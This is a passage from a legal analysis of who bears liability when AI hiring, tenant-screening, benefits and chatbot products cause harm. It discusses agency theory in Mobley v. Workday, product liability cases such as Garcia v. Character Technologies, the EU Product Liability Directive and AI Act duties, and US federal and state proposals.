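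Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair reply to inferring bias from a long run of rejections, as Mobley's complaint did. But it doesn't show that the features are harmless, because a rejection looks the same to an applicant whatever caused it. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features enabled. The applicants would again need the employers' records to do this.

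Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proven that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

### Can an agent's methods be a secret from its principal?

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends Lin's theory with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship exists if:

1. the principal shows that it wants the agent to act for it;
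2. the agent acts on the principal's behalf;
3. the agent is subject to the principal's control;
4. the agent agrees, or simply does what the principal asked.

Most of the requirements for agency are easy to satisfy. An employer signs a contract and uploads its vacancies, and the vendor screens applicants for the employer's benefit. Control is harder to show, because the employer can't inspect the vendor's decision rules or watch them operate. This makes the vendor look more like an independent contractor that works by its own methods. An employer that says it doesn't understand its screening software is, in effect, helping the vendor argue that it isn't the employer's agent.

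Chang answers with a principle he calls "functional control inversion". The employer has given up moment-to-moment screening but keeps the right to control the relationship. It can end the contract, turn off or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. Under the Restatement, a right of control survives even if nobody uses it. Someone can also be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgment, so a client who couldn't follow a lawyer's reasoning would still be the lawyer's principal.

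I expect courts to accept this much, since agency requires far less control than employment does. But it makes the control requirement very easy to meet. A company can also cancel its spreadsheet subscription or ignore what the spreadsheet shows, and Lin was clear that a spreadsheet's maker is not an agent. The work the employer handed over must therefore be what distinguishes Workday. Lin's order supports that reading. She hardly discussed the employers' power over Workday, and she counted the absence of "tight control" as a reason to hold Workday liable, because suing the employers alone might not change what Workday did.

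Chang's own test is how much weight a vendor's product carries in the decision. Under it, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects applicants before anyone sees them, but not if it only supplies a searchable database. The hard cases are products such as HiredScore's, which make recommendations for recruiters to review. For these, Chang would ask whether recruiters actually consider the recommendations or merely approve them.

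This is a sensible question, but it could hurt the applicants in *Mobley*. Recruiters at one company may follow every recommendation while those at another ignore them, so the same product could make Workday an agent of the first company but not of the second. Workday now argues in court that agency could only be judged job by job, and that applicants therefore should not be allowed to sue as a group. A vendor may also have no way of knowing how its customers' recruiters behave.

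Chang argues more convincingly that the theory can survive changes in federal law and policy. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The next year the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and the president, in an April 2025 order against disparate impact liability, told agencies to give such cases low priority. None of this changed the words "any agent" in Title VII or its provision allowing disparate impact claims, and private applicants can still sue.

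California has gone further. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have defined an agent to include anyone who exercises a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, even through an automated system. The regulation and the applicants' latest complaint both came after Lin's order, and the applicants were trying to win in front of her, so the three are not very independent, although Chang counts them as independent sources that agree. The regulation is still useful to applicants who can sue under California law. In June 2026, Lin let the *Mobley* applicants' California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

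### Two tenant-screening products

Two housing cases suggest what may decide *Mobley* if it goes to trial. The Fair Housing Act's ban on making housing unavailable for discriminatory reasons is not limited to landlords, so tenants can sue a screening company without proving that it was the landlord's agent. But they still have to connect the company to the landlord's refusal to rent.

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. A company called SafeRent gave her a score of 324, and she needed 443. The management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, she and others alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers that would pay much of the rent. A federal judge let the Fair Housing Act claims against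 SafeRent continue in July 2023. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to five years of limits on scoring voucher holders.

The other case, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*, involved the same business under an earlier name. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son Mikhail to move into her flat. The landlord used CrimSAFE, which searched for criminal records in categories the landlord had selected. It flagged Mikhail over a shoplifting charge that had since been withdrawn. Judge Vanessa Bryant let the discrimination claims go to trial, but in July 2023 she ruled for CoreLogic on those claims. She found that the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision. The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit.

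The most important difference is who decided what counted against an applicant. SafeRent chose the factors in its score and how to weigh them, whereas CrimSAFE applied a landlord's choices, as the spreadsheet does in Lin's example. The landlord's freedom to disagree also matters, and Louis had an unusually clear statement that her landlord had no such freedom. But the judge in *SafeRent* ruled before trial, assuming that the tenants' allegations were true, while Bryant had heard the evidence. The claims against CoreLogic had also survived until trial, so SafeRent might have won if it had not settled.

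Workday's Candidate Skills Match falls somewhere between the two products. The employer writes the job posting, and Workday's software rates how well an applicant's skills match it as strong, good, fair or low. Workday will presumably emphasize the employer's role in writing the posting, while the applicants emphasize the software's role in rating them.

### Suing over the report instead

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, two job applicants argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, like the credit checks that lenders buy. This claim does not rely on agency or discrimination. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people rights over consumer reports, including the right to see what is in their file and dispute mistakes. An employer must also get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and give her a copy before using it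 to reject her.

This route could suit applicants who don't know why software marked them down, because they would not have to show that it treated any group worse. According to Halle Privacy, a newsletter on workplace privacy, a wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000. For a million applicants with one violation each, that would be at least $100 million, and none of them would have to prove that they lost a job because of a score. But applicants would have to prove that Eightfold's breach was wilful, which includes reckless disregard of the law, so what the company understood about its legal duties would matter again.

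Chang thinks the lawyers chose this law because Eightfold only makes recommendations, which makes it harder to argue that Eightfold is its customers' agent. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that the Act could cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. No court appears to have decided yet whether Eightfold's scores are consumer reports.

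## Product liability along the supply chain

The job applicants suing Workday have to show that it was acting for the employers. Product liability law requires a simpler connection, since it lets a person injured by a defective product sue the companies that made and sold it. Under strict liability, a vendor could owe damages for a defect it didn't know about. But the AI system has to count as a product, and the harm has to be a kind that the law compensates.

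The deployer is rarely the defendant in a product liability case, since it neither made nor sold the product. When a county or a landlord deploys an AI system, product liability matters mostly as a way to hold the companies that made or sold the system responsible.

### Defects in manufacture, design and warnings

The Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, which a body of American lawyers published in 1998 to guide judges, defines three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, as a cracked bottle does. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. Software seldom has this kind of defect because every copy is the same. The fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool comes close, since the tool showed some call workers scores that its designers did not intend them to see.

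A design defect affects every copy of a product. Under the Restatement, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. For example, an integrator might have been able to design its home-care product to refer every large cut in hours to a nurse. If that check would cost $60,000 a year and prevent three falls costing $50,000 each, its absence looks like a defect. Weighing costs this way is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes the Restatement's 1998 approach as more like negligence than strict liability. Some states keep an older test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

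A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable warnings or instructions about a foreseeable risk. The integrator's product might have this defect if it tended to give low scores to people with cerebral palsy and the manual didn't mention it.

| Defect | What the claimant must show | Does it matter what the maker could have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departed from its intended design | No |
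| Design | A reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes under the Restatement, less so under the consumer test |
| Warnings | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes in most states |

### Risks that nobody could have discovered

A seller's ignorance is usually no defence. Strict liability traditionally extends to every business that sells the product, so a shop can be liable for a sealed tin of contaminated soup it could not inspect. The customer can find the shop more easily than the cannery, and the shop can press the cannery to pay or to improve. Many American states now excuse a blameless shop if the customer can recover from the manufacturer. An integrator that builds a laboratory's model into its own product would struggle to use that defence, because it manufactured the finished product.

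Knowledge becomes relevant again if a defendant argues that nobody could have discovered the danger when the product went on sale. Lawyers call this the state of the art defence. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies use it. Few American courts have followed that decision, and most now expect a claimant alleging a missing warning to show that the risk was at least discoverable.

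The defence is much harder to establish than "we did not understand it", because it depends on what experts could have known. European law has included a version since 1985. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that it refers to the most advanced knowledge in the world that the manufacturer could have obtained. The court's adviser gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. A vendor whose engineers had not read the leading papers on its type of model could not use that excuse.

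The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) is a closer parallel to AI. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for a time no test could show which bags were infected. The judge held that the defence no longer applied once people knew of the risk, even without such a test. If other courts reason in the same way, the defence will not help AI vendors much, because vendors also know that their systems will make errors, even if they can't predict which ones.

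### Whether software is a product

The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if the way people distribute and use them is similar enough to that of tangible property. Software sold on a disk looks fairly similar to a product, but software that runs on the vendor's computers and returns an answer looks more like a service. A person harmed by a service normally has to prove negligence.

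Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which can be products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might also be a product.

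A risk score is information, like the encyclopedia, but officials may follow it as mechanically as a pilot follows a chart. The Third Circuit's *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) concerned the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that New Jersey's courts use to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will flee or endanger the community. Days after a court released one defendant, he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son, and she sued the foundation responsible for the formula.

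The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case because the foundation did not distribute the formula commercially and because a formula is neither tangible property nor anything like it. Judge Cheryl Krause agreed with the trial judge that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free speech concerns.

*Rodgers* gives commercial vendors less protection than it seems to. The opinion is not binding precedent, and Rodgers's lawyers did not dispute the point about commercial distribution and barely discussed what a product is. A company that sells its scores also could not use the court's first reason. But according to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), the defendant's own account, the trial judge also found that the formula "merely informs a judge's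 decision". A vendor could still use that reasoning to argue that the judge who used the score caused the harm, even if the score is a product.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was more receptive to a claim about a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI's app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

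Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She refused permission for an immediate appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and other lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). So no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's view that it could be a product.

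Later cases have not settled the question. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). The verdict was for negligence, so it does not establish that the platforms are products. The next month a federal judge refused to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's suicide (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). That suit includes strict liability claims, but the judge was deciding whether to wait for a similar case in state court.

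Developers still dispute that their AI systems are products. In a motion to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Google made a similar argument in May 2026 about the changing outputs of chatbots (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). A North Carolina couple is now suing Google for product liability over Gemini, its AI model, on school-issued Chromebooks, alleging that Google negligently released a dangerous version (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). Their claim is against Google as the developer, although a school deployed the system.

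Conway's distinction would be hard for the home-care applicant to use. Age checks and reporting buttons are easy to separate from what a chatbot says, but a home-care product does little except produce a number, and that number harmed her. Her lawyers could call the weights behind the number a design choice, while the integrator would call the number information, as the foundation did in *Rodgers*. Her best argument is probably that the product lacked a safeguard, such as the referral to a nurse, because that argument does not require treating the number itself as a product.

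### Component makers, modifiers and expert buyers

If an AI system is a product, a claimant may still have to work out which company in the supply chain made it defective. Under American law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in fitting the component into the product and this made the product defective. For example, a company that sells sound bolts is not liable for a badly designed bridge if all it did was supply the bolts.

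Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model began at Google, and that Google supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed. Conway held that these allegations were enough to treat Google as a component maker. It would not have been enough that Character.AI used similar technology that Google had made public. Google's knowledge mattered only to a separate claim that it had aided and abetted Character.AI. That claim required Google to have actually known that the company was distributing a defective product, and Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could support the claim.

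Under this rule, the laboratory behind the home-care product would not be liable if its model was sound and the integrator added the wrong eligibility rules. It might be liable if its engineers had helped adapt the model. Like the Michigan rulings on state action, the rule gives a cautious laboratory a reason to keep its engineers out of its customers' projects.

A company further down the chain can take over responsibility by changing the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered machine. Other states are more willing to hold a manufacturer liable if it should have foreseen the alteration. That difference matters for AI because developers often sell models for customers to adapt.

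Warnings can also shift responsibility. A drug company usually meets its duty by warning the doctor who prescribes a drug, even if the patient never sees the warning. Some courts apply a similar rule to expert buyers. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier may rely on a buyer to warn users if that reliance is reasonable and the supplier either gave the buyer adequate warnings or knew that the buyer understood, or should have understood, the specific danger.

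If the home-care manual clearly gives the error rates for people with cerebral palsy, the integrator may have done enough by sending it to the county. The county would then be responsible for not opening it. But the integrator's reliance on the county has to be reasonable. If county officials had repeatedly told the integrator that they didn't understand the product, it would have more trouble arguing that it could leave the warnings to them. A deployer's admitted ignorance could therefore keep some of the responsibility with the vendor, but only if the deployer admitted it before the harm.

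### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and information as such is still not a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones. A later update that substantially modifies an older product may bring it under the new rules.

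A victim can claim her full loss from the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. A private hospital might therefore be liable as a manufacturer if it retrained a diagnostic model on its own scans, but not if it used the model unchanged. The AI Act has its own rule for when a deployer takes on a provider's duties.

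The new rules on evidence address opacity. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

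If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or its link to her injury, even after disclosure, she needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant may try to rebut the presumption. How much this helps her depends on the country. German judges normally have to be firmly convinced of a fact, so the rule meaningfully lowers the standard of proof there. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the change there may be small. In either country, a manufacturer that says its system is too complicated for anyone to explain may help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult.

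The disclosure duty applies only to the parties to the lawsuit, though. If the hospital holds the logs and the patient sues only the software company, she will need another procedure to get them.

Manufacturers keep several defences. They can use the state-of-the-art defence, but it now also covers the period after sale when the product remains under their control. A vendor that continues to update its model therefore has to keep up with research after the sale. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. A component maker can escape liability if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. A manufacturer cannot limit its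 liability to the injured person by contract.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a draft only in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, but a claimant generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

### Proposals in the United States

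Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have gone further. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would make every AI system a product under federal law. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be liable for supplying the product in an unreasonably dangerous condition, even if it had taken all possible care. For warnings, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the malfunction doctrine, courts could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened.

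Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. Otherwise, it would not be liable merely for using the system. The county could therefore know that its scores were wrong, keep using the product as intended, and owe nothing under the bill, although it might still be liable for negligence under state law.

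An exception applies if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, in which case the deployer may owe whatever the developer would have owed. This could happen quite often. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The bill would let a deployer try to recover its payment from the developer, but it would probably recover little from a bankrupt company. A deployer would therefore have a strong reason to check a vendor's finances before buying, and less reason to check its scores.

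The bill would also make some contract terms unenforceable. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights, dictate where or how claims are heard, or unreasonably limit its liability for harm. Many of the liability caps common in AI contracts would be open to challenge, though judges would have to decide which limits are unreasonable.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with dangerous technologies, published two model bills for state legislatures. No state appears to have enacted either. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could shift responsibility to someone who had altered the model only by proving that the alteration caused the harm and was not reasonably foreseeable, which is almost the opposite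 of the rule in *Robinson*. Routine fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's own data, would not count as an alteration.

Under this bill, developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable. In dividing the cost among them, the court would consider each one's access to information about the model. A deployer that never had access might therefore owe a smaller share. A deployer that had the error rates but didn't read them would not get this reduction, because the bill refers to access, not knowledge. A deployer that signed away its access might also owe less, unless the court counted that decision against it. The bill would void any promise to indemnify the developer and let a court draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce records it should have kept for six years.

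The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would cover disasters, such as those that cause 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable, as people who blast with dynamite are, and the claimant would not have to prove a defect. Deployers and integrators independent of the developer would be exempt from this law, whatever they knew, but could still be liable under other laws.

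Critics objected to expanding AI liability before these bills appeared. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argued that judges and state officials may lack the expertise to set standards for a technology that nobody fully understands, and that different laws in each state would burden small companies most. A federal law such as the AI LEAD Act would partly address the inconsistency between states, but it would still let them adopt stronger protections. Model bills for individual states could make the inconsistency worse.

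Hyperdimensional warns that broad liability could halt the growth that software has brought, and prefers contracts in which companies agree in advance who will bear which risks. This suits a developer and a hospital with good lawyers but, as a reader's comment on the essay pointed out, works less well for a patient who signed nothing. The essay suggests that such contracts could provide for injured third parties and that lawmakers could set minimum terms, but then the law would again decide what developers owe to people outside the contract.

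The essay is more persuasive about catastrophes. It argues that liability does little to prevent them because managers tend to ignore very large and unlikely losses. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose. A company worth $5 billion loses at most $5 billion whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $100 billion, so strict liability gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster.

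### Losses that product liability does not cover

Most people in the benefits, hiring and housing cases would gain little from American product liability law, even if every court agreed that software is a product, because it mainly compensates injury and property damage. Claimants can recover financial losses that follow from an injury, such as wages lost while in hospital, but usually not financial losses alone. The falsely accused claimants in Michigan lost their tort claims against the MiDAS companies partly for this reason.

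The EU directive has a similar limit. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Its preamble explains that purely financial loss, discrimination and invasions of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

A home-care applicant who falls without her evening carer may therefore have a product liability claim, if she can show that the fault made the product unsafe and caused her fall. An applicant who pays a neighbour to come in probably has no such claim, and the same is true of a rejected job applicant or tenant. The applicant who falls is also better placed in negligence.

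The AI LEAD Act would go further, because its definition of harm includes financial injury. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let each state's existing law determine which types of loss are compensable, and it excludes models built for a single task, including many scoring tools. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including discrimination claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

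## Laws that require providers and deployers to find out

Negligence and product liability claims usually begin after someone has been hurt, and the injured person has to show what went wrong. A statute can instead require an organisation to investigate, keep records and monitor from the start. Under such a statute, a county that never checks its home-care scores breaks the law even if every score is right. The county can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about errors, because the law required it to check for them.

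A legal duty to investigate works only if ignoring it costs more than complying. Suppose an audit would cost a county $40,000 and uncover errors leading to $150,000 in claims that nobody could otherwise have proved. Skipping the audit saves the county $190,000. If a regulator catches one in four counties that skip it, the fine has to exceed $760,000 before a county that cares only about money will do the audit.

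### The EU AI Act's chain of duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed law of this kind. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists such systems, including those that decide who qualifies for public benefits, screen job applicants or score people's credit. Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, so the integrator would be the provider of its home-care product if it sold the product in the EU. The laboratory would be the provider of a general-purpose model and would have separate duties.

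Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The instructions must state the system's tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The integrator would probably have to give the county the product's error rates for people with cerebral palsy, but it would not have to give them to the applicants.

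Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its main capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. In experiments, however, trained reviewers often accepted wrong advice. The provider can build safeguards into the product or leave some for the deployer to carry out.

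Under Article 25, a deployer or integrator takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk purpose. A county that asked a general-purpose chatbot how many hours of care each applicant needed would probably meet the third condition. It would then have to test and document the system as a provider would.

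The original provider has to help the new one. The European Commission's *Article 25* page shows that amendments in 2026 expanded this duty to include sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying, perhaps in a single line of its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

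A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is unclear how far back along a supply chain the second rule reaches. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

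Article 26 sets out the deployer's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

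Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties of care. The deployer must have a monitoring system but does not have to guarantee that it will prevent harm. They consider the duty to suspend absolute. A deployer probably has "reason" to suspend if the evidence is in its own files, so leaving complaints unread would be a poor excuse. But the Act requires deployers to monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions. If those instructions include little about what to check, a deployer can comply while checking little.

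Under Article 27, some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, lists public authorities and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices among the deployers covered. A private employer with a hiring tool is generally exempt. The assessment covers whom the system will affect, how it might harm them, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an assessment the provider has already done, which saves work but lets the deployer use the provider's understanding of the system instead of developing its own.

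The last duty is to the person affected. Under Article 86, someone who faces a significant adverse decision based on an Annex III system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. The county would have to provide the explanation even though an outside company built the product.

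### What applies in the EU now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13, 14, 25, 26 and 27 until 2 December 2027 for those systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

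The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of an unchanged system are also exempt, so a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Many tools may lose the exemption fairly soon because providers update their products often, but the exemption gives providers a reason to delay a major redesign, including one that would fix a fault. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

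The amendments did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect beside the similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR right already applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that the customer was entitled to learn how the check had used their personal data, and that giving them a complicated formula would not be enough. The GDPR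 also gives people a right to compensation for breaches, which the AI Act does not.

Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, directly concerns understanding. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the amended text, which has applied since July 2026, they only have to take measures to support its development and need not guarantee any particular level. The amendments also allow deployers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to look for harmful bias, but do not require them to look for it.

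Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the amendments left in place the existing duties of companies that make general-purpose models. These companies must give integrators information about their models, though Reed and colleagues note that this information is generic. A company has to document known biases in its training data, but it doesn't have to work out how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

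*Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it would begin enforcing the rules then in force from 2 August 2026. Enforcement cannot yet include fining deployers for breaching Article 26, because the duties in that article have not started. Once they start, national authorities will enforce most of them. The EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* reports that anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to an authority. An injured person who wants damages has to use other law, such as the revised Product Liability Directive.

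### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Developers would have had to give deployers documentation about a system's training data, limitations and testing. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system every year and tell people when they used one. They would also have had to explain adverse decisions and offer a chance to correct the data and appeal. A company that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

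The reporting duty gave companies a reason not to discover anything, and the yearly review was meant to make them look. But in a case brought by the attorney general, a company that had followed the required procedures would have started with a presumption that it had used reasonable care, so companies would have benefited from completing an assessment even if they learned little from it.

The legislature delayed the 2024 law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect. The new law, due to start on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty of care, the risk management programmes and the yearly assessments. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must still tell people about automated decisions, explain adverse ones, and offer correction and human review.

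Colorado therefore kept most of the duties to pass on information but dropped most of the duties to gather it. A deployer can tell a rejected applicant what role the software played without having checked whether the software rejects the wrong people.

### California's separate rules

California has no single equivalent, but in 2025 its privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. These businesses must tell people before using the software, explain its role on request, and often let people opt out. A business that supplies such software to another business must also share the facts it has that the customer needs for its own risk assessment. The rules do not cover government agencies, including counties.

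Under these rules, software does not count as replacing human decisions if someone knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A business that claims to be exempt because a person made the decision therefore has to show that the person understood the output.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep records from automated systems for four years. They do not require testing for bias, but in a discrimination case a court can consider whether the employer tested, how well and how recently, and what it did about the results. An employer that claims privilege over its test results, as Workday did, may find it hard to rely on them. The state's ban on arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously does not require anyone to investigate.

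The legislature has also tried to regulate software that manages workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. As introduced, it would require employers to have a person independently check an automated system's output before relying on that output to discipline or dismiss a worker.

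### Federal agencies as buyers

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to US federal agencies, one on using AI and one on buying it. Agencies had a year to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They had to test these systems and assess their impact before use, monitor them afterwards, train the staff who operate them and offer people a way to appeal. An agency had to stop using a system that didn't meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

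The buying memorandum covered contracts that agencies put out to tender from October 2025. It told agencies to secure terms that let them test and monitor what they buy, and to make vendors give notice before adding new AI features. The notice requirement would address the problem of vendors adding AI to an existing subscription unannounced. A further memorandum in December 2025 told agencies buying large language models to ask for documents such as descriptions of the model and its limits, but to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

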